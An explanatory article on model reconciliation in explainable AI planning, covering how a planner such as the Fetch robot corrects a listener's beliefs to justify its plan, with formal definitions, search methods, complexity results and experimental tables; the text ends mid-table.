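# Model reconciliation: AI explanations that correct what people believe

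## Why an explanation depends on what the listener already believes

In model reconciliation, an AI system explains a decision by correcting the beliefs that make the decision look wrong. The method comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) named the method and first stated it formally in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

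Their example is the Fetch, a robot with an arm on a wheeled base, which has to carry a block from one place to another. It picks up the block, folds its arm in, drives across and puts the block down. The folding looks unnecessary to an observer who doesn't know that the Fetch must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may tip over.

Suppose the observer asks why the robot tucked its arm. The robot could answer that its planner found no plan with fewer than four steps. That is true, but it leaves the observer more puzzled than before, because the observer can think of a three-step plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call this kind of explanation, which defends the plan from the robot's own knowledge, a "soliloquy". The robot could instead answer that its base cannot drive unless the arm is tucked. This changes one of the observer's beliefs without describing the plan or the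 search behind it, and the observer can then work out that the three-step plan would fail.

A defence can happen to include the fact the observer is missing. If the robot listed every condition behind every step, it would mention the arm at some point, and with only four steps the observer would probably notice. In a long plan, the observer would have to search all the conditions for the one that conflicts with what they believe. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that a soliloquy may suit an expert who debugs the system and knows how it works internally, but they object to using one for anyone else.

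Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. By that definition the correction is also a justification, since it leaves out the planner's search. The two answers differ in their premises, since the defence starts from what the robot's model contains and the correction starts from something the observer has wrong.

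### The vocabulary of planning

A planner works from a model, which describes the task in facts and rules. Researchers often write the model in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The robot example needs only a few terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the robot example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The facts that hold at one moment | At the start, robot and block are at the first location and the gripper is empty |
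| Action | Something the robot can do to change the state | Pick up, tuck, move, put down |
| Precondition | A fact that must hold before an action can happen | The arm must be tucked before the robot moves |
| Effect | A fact that an action makes true or false | After moving, the robot is at the second location and no longer at the first |
| Cost | A number that stands for the expense of an action | One unit per action, so the plan costs four |
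| Optimal plan | A sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost | Pick up, tuck, move, put down |
| Foil | The alternative the listener expected | Pick up, move, put down |

The robot's plan would also work in the observer's version of the task, but it takes four actions where three would be enough, because the observer's version of "move" lacks a precondition. For Chakraborti and colleagues, a plan calls for an explanation when, as here, it is optimal in one model but not in the other. They argue that if both parties had the same model and reasoned equally well, the best possible plan would need no explaining.

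The robot could also avoid the question by doing what people expect. Planning researchers call this explicable behaviour, and it sometimes takes less effort than explaining. For the Fetch, it would mean driving with its arm out.

The 2017 method assumes that the listener reasons as well as the planner and can therefore work out the optimal plan from a corrected model. This assumption is harmless for a four-step plan but implausible for one with four hundred steps. A listener who can't work out the plan needs help beyond the correction. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat this difference in reasoning ability as a separate problem. The remedies they survey include simplifying the task and letting people ask about particular alternatives.

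### Whose beliefs, and about what

Model reconciliation involves three models. The first is the AI's model, which holds the facts, rules, costs and goals from which the AI derives its decision. The second is the listener's model, which is what the listener believes the AI's model to be. The AI can't observe the listener's model directly, so it uses a third model, its estimate of the second. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish all three from a person's model of their own goals and abilities, which a robot needs for other purposes, such as offering help or staying out of the way. They add that the listener's model describes expectations, so the robot may be unable to carry out a plan that works in it. The three-step plan is an example.

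In practice, researchers tend to treat the second and third models as one. The founding paper assumes that the AI has the listener's full model, in the same format as its own, to focus on computing the explanation. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish the two models but then use one symbol for both, because the robot has only the estimate. This is convenient, but it hides the risk that a wrong estimate will lead the AI to correct a mistake the listener never made and miss the one they did.

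*Human-Aware Planning Revisited* offers a partial safeguard against a wrong estimate of what the person believes. If a sound explanation leaves the person unsatisfied, the robot can infer that its estimate is wrong and seek more information. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), which is about passing a task from one party to another, rejects a model of the recipient's beliefs as "an unverifiable estimate". Its system instead reconciles reports about the state of the task and tracks the source of each. "Unverifiable" seems a little strong, since a failed explanation is evidence of a bad estimate. A successful explanation is weaker evidence of a good estimate than it seems, though, because people may accept an explanation that missed their actual confusion.

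An observer can be wrong about the robot, as in the Fetch example, or about the world, as in the rescue scenario of Chakraborti and colleagues. In that scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows on a map made before the disaster. Rubble has closed some routes and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's path looks odd on the old map. If the robot reports that a corridor is blocked, the commander learns about both the building and the information the robot is using. The planning algorithms treat both kinds of mistake the same way. A blocked corridor is a difference in the starting state and a missing precondition is a difference in an action, but each counts as one change.

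When an AI is mistaken, its explanation can correct what a person believes about the AI without teaching them anything new about the world. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. In one example, a user asks why the robot cannot grasp a "greenish cup". The robot's object database includes a green mug, but its record of the current scene does not. When the robot explains this, the user learns what it has failed to detect, but nothing new about what is on the table.

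Besch and colleagues sort such mismatches by whether they concern objects or actions, and whether they concern general knowledge or the current scene. For example, the user may think the robot can cut apples when nobody has trained it to. In another case, the robot can pour in general but will not pour now because it has not detected that it is already holding the thermos. They also allow for questions that involve no mismatch, such as when someone asks why the robot cannot pick up an object it can pick up.

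An explanation can accurately describe the AI's model and still be wrong about the world, because the AI can explain only from the model it has. A listener who believes a robot's report that "the corridor is blocked" is trusting that its sensors are right as well as that it reports its model truthfully.

### What people expect of an explanation

Support for the idea that explanations should start from the listener comes mostly from outside computer science. Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Most work on explainable AI, he complained, relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Three of his findings have become a standard checklist in planning. (A fourth, that citing causes works better than citing probabilities, gets less attention there.)

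Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of some alternative (the foil), even if they leave the foil unsaid. Miller gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either action. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper by Miller and co-authors that draws on the survey, notes that the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases and can ignore every cause they share. Someone who names the plan they expected also indicates roughly which part of the AI's model they do not understand.

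Explanations are selective. People pick one or two causes from a very long list and do not expect the rest. Explanations are also social, by which Miller means that the explainer transfers knowledge as part of an interaction and shapes the explanation to fit what they think the other person believes. This is close to a description of model reconciliation.

Feature-importance scores, a common form of explanation in machine learning, do worse on this checklist. They rate how much each input contributed to the output. For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that counted most. Another of Miller's examples is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, a sufficient answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Feature-importance scores might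 well rank the number of legs highest, but that would not help a user who thinks beetles also have eight legs. This user would learn that legs mattered, but not how they distinguish the two animals. They need to be told that beetles have six legs, which a more precise score would not show.

The score is not social at all, because it comes out the same whoever is asking. It can be selective in a limited way, since a display may show only the top few features, but it ranks them by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether the user already knew about them. Whether it is contrastive depends on the method. Shapley values, a popular score from game theory, divide up the difference between one output and the average output, so they do make a comparison, but not the comparison with beetles that the user asked for. More broadly, Miller argues that laying out the causes of a decision is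 causal attribution, which he distinguishes from explanation and considers, in many cases, the easiest part of the job.

Sreedharan and colleagues argue that model reconciliation has all three properties. It is social because the AI computes the explanation from its estimate of the listener's model. It is contrastive because once the plan is optimal in the listener's model, it is at least as good as any foil the listener could raise, whether or not they mention it. It is selective because the algorithms look for the smallest amount of information needed.

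The last of these fits least well. The people in Miller's survey select causes by criteria such as how abnormal a cause is, and their choices show well-documented biases. Counting corrections is a much cruder rule, and Sreedharan and colleagues offer an explanation's length only as a first approximation of how hard it is to understand. A single correction about an obscure part of the robot could easily be harder to understand than two about things the listener can see.

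### From expert systems to model reconciliation

Expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, prompted a burst of AI research on explanation more than three decades before Miller's survey. That research then slowed, and revived when people began to worry about AI decisions they could not inspect.

Most earlier work on explanation in planning used a single model. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes several examples. To explain why an action is in a plan, Seegebarth and colleagues (2012) traced a chain from the action's effects, through the preconditions they satisfy, to the goal. For tasks with no solution, Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010) computed "excuses", changes to the starting facts that would have made a plan possible. These methods provide useful information about a task, but they assume that the listener shares the planner's description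 of it. Planners that shared their work with people had much the same bias. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote in 2017 that in those systems it was the humans who entered the land of the planners.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati (2017) cite several earlier papers as background to the soliloquy, including one that Subbarao Kambhampati wrote in 1990. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) links their approach to an older idea from psychology, theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs to others, and credits the concept to Premack and Woodruff (1978). The four researchers added a way to compute with it. They treated the listener's model as something a program can edit, one correction at a time, until the plan is optimal in that model, and they required every correction to agree with the AI's own model.

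The AI still has to choose what to correct. Its model and the listener's may differ in many places, but only a few of those differences matter to the plan being explained, and finding them takes a lot of computation.

The listener also may not end up better informed, because the 2017 method aims to make one plan look right and can leave other false beliefs uncorrected. The 2017 paper defends this by comparison with schools, which teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. The comparison is partly fair, but a pupil can expect a later lesson, while a person observing the Fetch robot may be driving it the next day with those false beliefs still in place.

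A listener's agreement with the plan is easy to record, but it doesn't show that the explanation corrected their beliefs. They may agree because they understand the robot better, because they have stopped arguing, or because the explanation gave them a new false belief that happens to support the plan.

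## Finding the smallest set of corrections

An AI system can always explain a plan by listing every difference between its own model and the listener's. A listener who accepts the list ends up with the AI's model, in which the plan is optimal. Since much of the list may be irrelevant to the plan, researchers look for shorter sets of corrections that still make the plan optimal in the listener's model. A program can take hours to find the shortest set.

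A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan and two models. The plan is optimal in the AI's model but not in the listener's, and a solution is a set of corrections that makes it optimal in the listener's model too.

### How a model becomes a set of statements

Chakraborti and colleagues split a planning model into statements of six forms so that a program can correct it one statement at a time.

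| Form of statement | In the robot example |
|---|---|
| The starting state includes a fact | The robot starts at the first location |
| The goal includes a fact | The block must end up at the second location |
| An action has a precondition | Moving requires a tucked arm |
| An action makes a fact true | Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch |
| An action makes a fact false | After moving, the robot is no longer at the first location |
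| An action has a cost | Moving costs one unit |

Each correction adds or removes one statement. The tidiest definition comes from Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*. Let $M_A$ be the AI's model, $M_L$ the listener's model, and $\Gamma(M)$ the set of statements that make up a model $M$. A set of corrections $E$ then has two parts, additions and deletions:

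$$E^+ \subseteq \Gamma(M_A) \setminus \Gamma(M_L) \qquad E^- \subseteq \Gamma(M_L) \setminus \Gamma(M_A)$$

In words, the AI may add only statements that are in its own model and missing from the listener's, and may delete only statements that are in the listener's model and missing from its own. The corrected model $M_L + E$ is

$$\Gamma(M_L + E) = (\Gamma(M_L) \setminus E^-) \cup E^+$$

and the size of the explanation is the number of additions plus the number of deletions. Because of the two limits, every correction brings the listener's model closer to the AI's. Without them, the program could make a plan look good by inventing rules.

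Counting this way gives odd results. A listener who has the wrong cost for an action needs two corrections, one to delete the old number and another to add the right number. The count also depends on how the model is written. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is a single correction if the model has one general rule for moving, but several if it has a separate rule for each pair of locations.

### What counts as an explanation

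Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$. This is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal, and infinity if it does not. Let $C^*(M)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$. An explanation is complete if

$$C(\pi, M_L + E) = C^*(M_L + E)$$

A listener may doubt a plan because it looks wasteful or impossible. The condition covers both doubts, since a plan that fails has infinite cost and can't be the cheapest. For listeners who can't always find the cheapest plan, *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) suggests accepting any plan whose cost is within a small margin of the lowest.

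Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) show that an explanation can be longer than necessary if the AI first convinces the listener that the plan works and only then that no other plan is better. Suppose the listener thinks a plan fails because one of its actions has a precondition that nothing satisfies. The AI might be able to fix this with a single correction, either by telling the listener that the action has no such precondition or by pointing out that an earlier action satisfies it. But learning about the earlier action's effect might also make a shortcut seem possible, if the listener doesn't know about the conditions that block it. The AI would then have to explain those conditions as well, so it needs to consider both goals when it chooses the first correction.

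Completeness was originally optional. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues counted any set of corrections as an explanation if it brought the plan closer to optimal in the listener's model. The 2021 definition requires the plan to be optimal in that model.

Both papers list three more properties that an explanation should have. It should be concise, meaning that it contains few corrections. It should be computable, meaning that the AI can find it in a reasonable time. And it should be monotonic, meaning that nothing true the listener learns later can overturn it. If $D$ is the set of all differences between the models, an explanation $E$ is monotonic when the plan is optimal in $M_L + E'$ for every $E'$ such that

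$$E \subseteq E' \subseteq D$$

Every monotonic explanation is complete, because $E'$ can be $E$ itself. The researchers compare this to medicine, where a doctor who gives a patient less detail than they would give a colleague must still avoid contradictions as treatment goes on.

They then define four types of explanation:

| Type | What it contains | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
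|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch explanation | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model patch explanation | Every difference between the models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete explanation (MCE) | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Minimally monotonic explanation (MME) | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal and keep it so | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

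A plan patch can leave out the difference that makes the observer doubt the plan. Suppose an observer believes that the Fetch can throw a block across the room. The robot's plan doesn't include throwing, so a plan patch would leave this out, and the observer would still think that throwing was quicker. A plan patch can also include differences that concern actions in the plan but are irrelevant to the observer's doubt.

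### The robot example in full

The Fetch's four-step plan (pick up, tuck, move, put down) is small enough to work through completely. The observer's model differs from the robot's in three ways:

- **A:** Moving requires a tucked arm.
- **B:** Moving requires the robot to crouch.
- **C:** Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The observer knows none of these, but does know that the robot has a separate crouch action, which lowers its torso without moving its arm. The three differences give eight possible sets of corrections. With each action counted as one unit, the results for each set are as follows.

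| Corrections given | Cheapest plan in the observer's model | Robot's four-step plan | Complete | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down (3) | Works, but costs one more | No | No |
| A | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Optimal | Yes | No |
| B | Pick up, crouch, move, put down (4) | Fails | No | No |
| C | Pick up, move, put down (3) | Works, but costs one more | No | No |
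| A and B | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down (5) | Fails | No | No |
| A and C | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Optimal | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down (4) | Optimal, but tied | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Optimal | Yes | Yes |

A on its own is the MCE, but it can stop working when the observer learns more. If they later read in a manual that the robot has to crouch before it moves, they know both A and B, and the robot's plan now looks impossible, even though both corrections are true. They don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so they expect a separate crouch. The plan looks right again only once they learn C.

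The smallest monotonic explanations have two corrections each. They are A with C and B with C. Chakraborti and colleagues use B with C as their example and correctly point out that it does not contain the MCE, which is A. But A with C does contain it, so a robot that had already told the observer A could make its explanation monotonic by adding C.

The definitions treat these two MMEs as equally good, but I-dotting aside, they answer different questions.

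With B and C, the observer knows that the robot must crouch but not that it must tuck its arm, so crouching without tucking appears to have the same cost as the robot's plan. The observer could reasonably ask why the robot tucked its arm. With A and C, there is no tie, because crouching does not tuck the arm. When a listener names a foil, Sreedharan and colleagues require the AI's plan to have a strictly lower cost than the foil. B and C fail that test if the foil is crouching without tucking.

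### Searching from the listener's model

With eight sets, anyone can check them all by hand. Ten differences give 1,024 sets and twenty give more than a million, so the order of the search matters. To find an MCE, Chakraborti and colleagues start from the listener's model and work towards the AI's:

1. Put the listener's model in a queue, with no corrections.
2. Take out the model with the fewest corrections so far and run a planner on it. If the AI's plan is as cheap as the best plan the planner finds, stop and return the corrections.
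3. Otherwise, create every model that is one correction closer to the AI's, discard any the program has already tested, add the rest to the queue, and go back to step 2.

Because the program tries every set of one correction before any set of two, the first set that works is the smallest possible. In the robot example, it tests the observer's original model, finds the three-step plan, and adds A, B and C to the queue. It finishes after two tests if it happens to pick A next, or after four if it picks A last.

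When choosing among sets of the same size, the program first tries corrections that concern an action in the AI's plan or in the listener's current best plan. If the listener believes another plan is better than the AI's, a correction that affects neither plan won't change that belief, so reaching a complete explanation requires a correction that affects at least one of them. The rule doesn't help with the Fetch, where all three differences concern moving or tucking.

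This search counts all corrections equally. A designer who thinks some corrections are harder to understand than others can give them different weights without changing the rest of the method.

### Searching from the AI's model

An MME is harder to find by starting from the listener's model, because the program would have to check each candidate against everything the listener might learn afterwards. Chakraborti and colleagues instead start from the AI's model, where the listener has every correction, and remove corrections from there. They look for the largest set that the AI can safely withhold, meaning that the plan stays optimal whichever of those corrections the listener later learns. The remaining corrections are the MME.

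For the Fetch, the search goes like this:

1. Withhold nothing. The plan is optimal.
2. Withhold one correction. Without A, the plan is still optimal, and the same is true without B. Without C, the plan fails, so the program rules out every set that withholds C.
3. Withhold both A and B. The three-step plan now looks better, so this fails too.

Every remaining set withholds C, so the program stops after testing five of the eight models. The robot can withhold at most one correction, either A or B, so it must give either B and C or A and C.

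One of the models the search skipped is the one in which the observer knows only A. The plan is optimal in that model, but skipping it is right because the observer could still learn B, and the plan would then fail. By ruling out whole families of sets in this way, the search expanded between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models on four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences each.

### Sizes and times

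Sreedharan and colleagues tested both searches on three standard planning tasks: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Logistics (delivering packages), and Rover (operating a planetary rover that collects samples and takes pictures). They created each listener's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the AI's model. The ranges below cover four problems per task, with times in seconds.

| Task | All differences | Plan patch | MCE | MME | Time for MCE | Time for MME |
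|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the MCE leaves out most of the differences, as intended. In Logistics it leaves out one difference or none, so the AI gains little or nothing by searching for it instead of listing everything. How much a search can shorten an explanation evidently depends on how many of the differences affect the plan. The plan patch is classed as concise, but it comes close to the full list in two of the three tasks.

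The researchers' rule of thumb is that an MCE is smaller than an MME and an MME is much smaller than the full list, but their results support this only in BlocksWorld. In the other two tasks, the MCE and the MME were the same size on every problem, so guaranteeing that later facts could not overturn the explanation required no extra corrections. In Rover, however, finding the MME took about 20 times as long as finding the MCE on three problems and nearly 300 times as long on the fourth.

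On Logistics problems, the MME search finishes first, reversing the usual order. Withholding any single correction spoiled the plan on most of these problems, so the MME search, which starts from the AI's side, stopped almost immediately. The search from the listener's side had to try nearly every combination before it reached a set of four or five corrections.

The researchers also used four new BlocksWorld problems to measure how the time to find an MCE grows with the number of differences. The slowest problem took 18.5 seconds with three differences, 110 seconds with five, about ten minutes with seven, and almost two hours with ten. The easiest went from 2 seconds to 48. Other factors clearly matter too, since the earlier BlocksWorld problems also had ten differences and took at most about two minutes. The search goes through the sets in order of size, so the size of the smallest explanation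 probably matters as much as the number of differences.

These artificial listeners had models that lacked some of the AI's rules but contained no extra ones. Real people also believe things that are false, and the gaps in their knowledge are unlikely to be random. The figures measure how the algorithms behave on damaged copies of the AI's model, so they may be a poor guide to how long an explanation a person would need.

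### Why the search is slow

Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. In their 2022 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues proved that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Problems in the better-known class NP may be hard to solve, but a proposed answer is easy to check. Here, even checking is hard, because the AI has to be sure that the corrected model allows no plan better than its own. The question is whether some set of corrections rules out every better plan. Problems with this "some" and "every" structure make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, and "complete" means that this one is as hard as any of them.

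Finding a plan within a given number of steps is NP-complete if that number is written in unary, with one mark per step. The proof therefore implies that explaining a plan is harder in the worst case than finding one of the same length, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

Progress on faster methods has been slow. In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) write that most methods still search blindly and that the available shortcuts are rudimentary. For example, in the 2021 tests, the rule about relevant actions cut the time on one BlocksWorld problem from 35 seconds to 12 but made almost no difference in Rover or Logistics.

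Their own proposal turns the two-layered question into a game between two players. The leader makes a limited number of corrections to the listener's model and then carries out the AI's plan in it. The follower wins by showing that the plan failed or by finding a better one. If the follower can't win, the leader's corrections are a complete explanation. Existing Stackelberg planners can solve games of this kind, so nobody has to write a special search. In the version they describe, the two models differ only in their starting facts, but this doesn't limit the method, because a program can give each disputed rule an extra starting fact that turns the rule on or off.

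Sreedharan and Bercher tried this on 100 problems, each with five random changes to the starting facts and a 30-minute limit. The game method and plain breadth-first search, which tries sets of corrections in order of size, both solved all 100. A solver based on propositional logic, from *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), solved 70. A second new method, which runs through every shorter sequence of actions, solved 18. The problems came in 20 groups of five, and breadth-first search was faster on average than the game method in half of the groups. The researchers attributed this to the explanations being short, with averages between 1 and 3.6 corrections. In BlocksWorld, where the explanations were longest, the game method was faster every time.

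### A cheaper test

Another way to save time is to weaken the check. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest replacing the full optimality test with three quicker ones:

1. The AI's plan works in the corrected model.
2. The plan has become cheaper than it was in the listener's original model, or the plan the listener expected no longer works.
3. Every action in the plan does something useful. At least one of its effects must satisfy a later action or the goal, and no action in between may undo it.

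Any optimal plan passes the third test, since dropping an action that contributed nothing would make the plan better. But a plan can pass all three tests without being optimal. In the robot example, the tests give the right answer. Once the observer knows A, the robot's plan works and every step in it has a purpose, while the three-step plan fails. In another case, a listener might wrongly believe in two shortcuts and expect the AI to take the shorter one. A correction that rules out the shorter one might satisfy all three tests, and the program would stop while the other shortcut still looked better to the listener than the AI's plan.

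Something like this seems to have happened in Logistics. On two of the four problems, the approximate search stopped after three corrections when a complete explanation needed five. Those were the problems where it saved the most time, finishing in 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100. It found explanations of the right size on all the other problems, but in BlocksWorld and Rover it was barely faster than the exact search, and on a few problems slightly slower. The large savings in these tests therefore came only from stopping too soon. The savings elsewhere may have been small because the rule for choosing the next correction still requires finding the best plan in each model, which is the slow calculation that the approximation was meant to avoid.

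### Doing what the listener expects

The AI can also switch to an explicable plan, which it can carry out and which is close to optimal in the listener's original model. This plan may be less efficient than the AI's best one. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018) illustrates this with a Mars rover and a Martian who has been spying on it. A software update lets the rover carry all its samples at once, but the Martian still has an older and very cautious picture of how it works. The rover needs one action to take a photograph from where it stands, but doing it the way the Martian expects takes six, including collecting soil and rock, sending the data for both, and emptying its store along the way. Explaining the update instead could take up to six corrections.

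The rover doesn't have to choose one extreme or the other. The 2018 method looks for a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $E$ together. The plan must work in the AI's model and be optimal in the corrected listener's model, and the method picks the pair with the lowest value of

$$|E| + \alpha \times \big(C(\pi, M_A) - C^*(M_A)\big)$$

The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is the extra cost of departing from the AI's best plan. $\alpha$ sets how many corrections the AI will give to save one unit of cost. When $\alpha$ is zero, the AI picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections. If every action costs one unit and $\alpha$ is larger than the total number of differences, the AI always chooses an optimal plan, because even one extra step would add more to the total than explaining every difference.

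Like the search for an MCE, this search starts from the listener's model and adds corrections, but at each stage it works out which plan the listener would now expect and how far that plan is from optimal for the AI. It stops when the expected plan is also optimal for the AI. This can take fewer corrections than choosing a plan first and explaining it afterwards, since the AI may have several optimal plans and some may need less correction than others. The same search covers every value of $\alpha$, so a designer can change $\alpha$ without running it again.

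In the rescue scenario, the commander expects the robot to take a corridor that is now blocked. The robot can clear rubble from another route, which requires only one correction, that the expected corridor is closed. It can also go through an opening left by collapsed walls, which is its lowest-cost route but requires three corrections, one for the closed corridor and two for the new openings. If clearing the rubble adds $d$ units of plan cost, the first option totals $1 + \alpha d$ and the second totals 3, so the robot should switch to the second once $\alpha$ exceeds $2/d$.

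Even the most predictable route needs one correction here, because the robot can't drive through a blocked corridor. The Fetch must also give some explanation. It can't move without tucking its arm, so no plan it can carry out would look optimal to the uninformed observer.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tested the trade-off with 27 people, who played the commander and judged whether routes on a map were optimal. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had an average cost of 16 and needed none. At face value, avoiding the first 1.5 corrections added 3 units to the plan cost and avoiding the last one added 7.5, so the plan cost rose faster as the robot came closer to needing no explanation. The averages come from different sets of maps,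 so the exact rates mean little.

The participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time, even though those plans were optimal on their own maps. The game encouraged caution by deducting 5 points for asking and 20 for a wrong answer. The researchers also point out that people are not perfect planners and may struggle to see that a route is the best one. The formula includes the robot's effort in carrying out and explaining a plan, but not the person's effort in understanding the plan and its explanation.

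## Estimating what the listener believes

The methods for finding a short explanation require a complete copy of the listener's model, which in practice the AI has to estimate. Watching the listener do similar tasks is not enough because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, this shows how people see their own task rather than what they expect of the robot. An observer who walks around with their arms out may still know that the Fetch robot has to tuck its arm.

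Researchers have replaced the complete copy with weaker evidence, such as a set of possible models, the listener's own questions and arguments, and ratings from earlier users.

### Putting probabilities on beliefs

Sometimes the AI knows most of the listener's model but is unsure about a few statements. It can then use an annotated model, a planning model that marks some preconditions, effects, starting facts or goals as merely possible. The AI gives each of these a probability that the listener believes it. With $k$ uncertain statements there are $2^k$ possible models, and the AI assumes one of them is the listener's.

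Let $U$ be the set of uncertain statements and $p_f$ the probability that the listener believes statement $f$. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues define the likelihood of a possible model $m$ as

$$L(m) = \prod_{f \in U,\ f \in m} p_f \ \times \prod_{f \in U,\ f \notin m} (1 - p_f)$$

The robustness of an explanation $E$ is the total likelihood of the models in which it works:

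$$R(E) = \sum_{m \,:\, \pi \text{ is optimal in } m + E} L(m)$$

Suppose the Fetch is sure that its observer doesn't know correction A, that moving requires a tucked arm. It is unsure about two other beliefs. With probability 0.6, the observer knows that moving requires the robot to crouch (B). With probability 0.3, the observer thinks that tucking the arm leaves the torso up, and so doesn't know C. If the robot gives only correction A, the results for the four possible models are as follows.

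| Observer knows that moving requires crouching | Observer thinks tucking leaves the torso up | Likelihood | Robot's plan after correction A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Fails |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Optimal |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Optimal |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Optimal |

Correction A fails only in the first model, so its robustness is 0.82. It is the best single correction, since B alone scores 0.70 and C alone scores 0.60. Giving no correction scores 0.42, because an observer who already knows B and C has no better plan in mind.

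Giving both A and C raises the robustness to 1 because the pair is a monotonic explanation, one of the Fetch's two smallest. The robot is unsure only whether the observer already knows certain true statements, and a monotonic explanation works whichever of them the observer knows.

The multiplication treats the beliefs as independent, which they often aren't. An observer who learned about crouching from the manual probably also read there that tucking lowers the torso. In that case the first model's probability is below 0.18, and correction A is safer than the calculation suggests. More seriously, robustness covers only the models in the set, so an explanation with a robustness of 1 can still fail if the listener has a false belief that the AI never considered.

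### One explanation for every model, or a question first

Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation with a robustness of 1 conformant. The AI could look for one by computing an explanation for each possible model, but this is slow and the results may not agree with one another. Their method needs only two models, however many are possible:

1. Build the most permissive model, in which every uncertain belief that would make planning easier is present and every one that would make it harder is absent.
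2. Build the strictest model by doing the reverse.
3. Add corrections to both models at once until the AI's plan is optimal in the permissive one and works in the strict one.

If the plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them. If no plan is better in the most permissive model, none is better in the others, because they allow fewer plans. For the Fetch, the strict model contains B but not C, and the permissive model contains C but not B. Correction A passes the test only in the permissive model, while A and C together pass in both.

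With only two possible models, this took about 11 seconds, no faster than handling each model separately. With 16 models, it took about 292 seconds instead of 936.

The same procedure can produce one explanation for several people. The annotated model marks statements that everyone believes as certain and those that only some believe as possible. In one version of the rescue scenario, the robot has to explain its route to a commander outside and to a colleague inside the building who has an additional false belief. Three corrections cover both people, although the commander needs only two.

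A conformant explanation often tells people things they already know. In another version of the rescue scenario, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, which gives 16 possible models. The robot's explanation has three corrections, one of which is that it needs a working hand to clear rubble, which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that such redundancy annoys people and may reduce their trust.

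The robot could first ask the commander a question, for example, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" If the commander says yes, the robot's plan is optimal in every remaining model of the commander's beliefs, so the robot has nothing to explain. If the commander says no, the robot goes on to further questions or corrections. An explanation in which each step depends on the answers so far is called a conditional explanation.

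To find one, the program builds a tree in which every question splits into two branches, one for each answer. After an unhelpful answer, the robot must still give the full explanation, so a search that counts both branches equally will seldom choose to ask. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give the higher-cost branch less weight. They score a question as the lower branch cost plus $\gamma$ times the higher one, and set $\gamma$ to 0.4 in their tests.

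The researchers tested both approaches on ten problems in each of three planning tasks. For each problem, they created a listener by deleting five random statements from the AI's model. They then made three statements uncertain, which gave eight possible models. The table shows averages over the ten problems.

| Task | Conformant: corrections | Conformant: time | Conditional: corrections | Conditional: questions | Conditional: time |
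|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 3.7 | 144 s | 3.0 | 1.8 | 255 s |
| Logistics | 5.0 | 537 s | 4.1 | 2.3 | 596 s |
| Rover | 2.5 | 80 s | 1.8 | 0.8 | 310 s |

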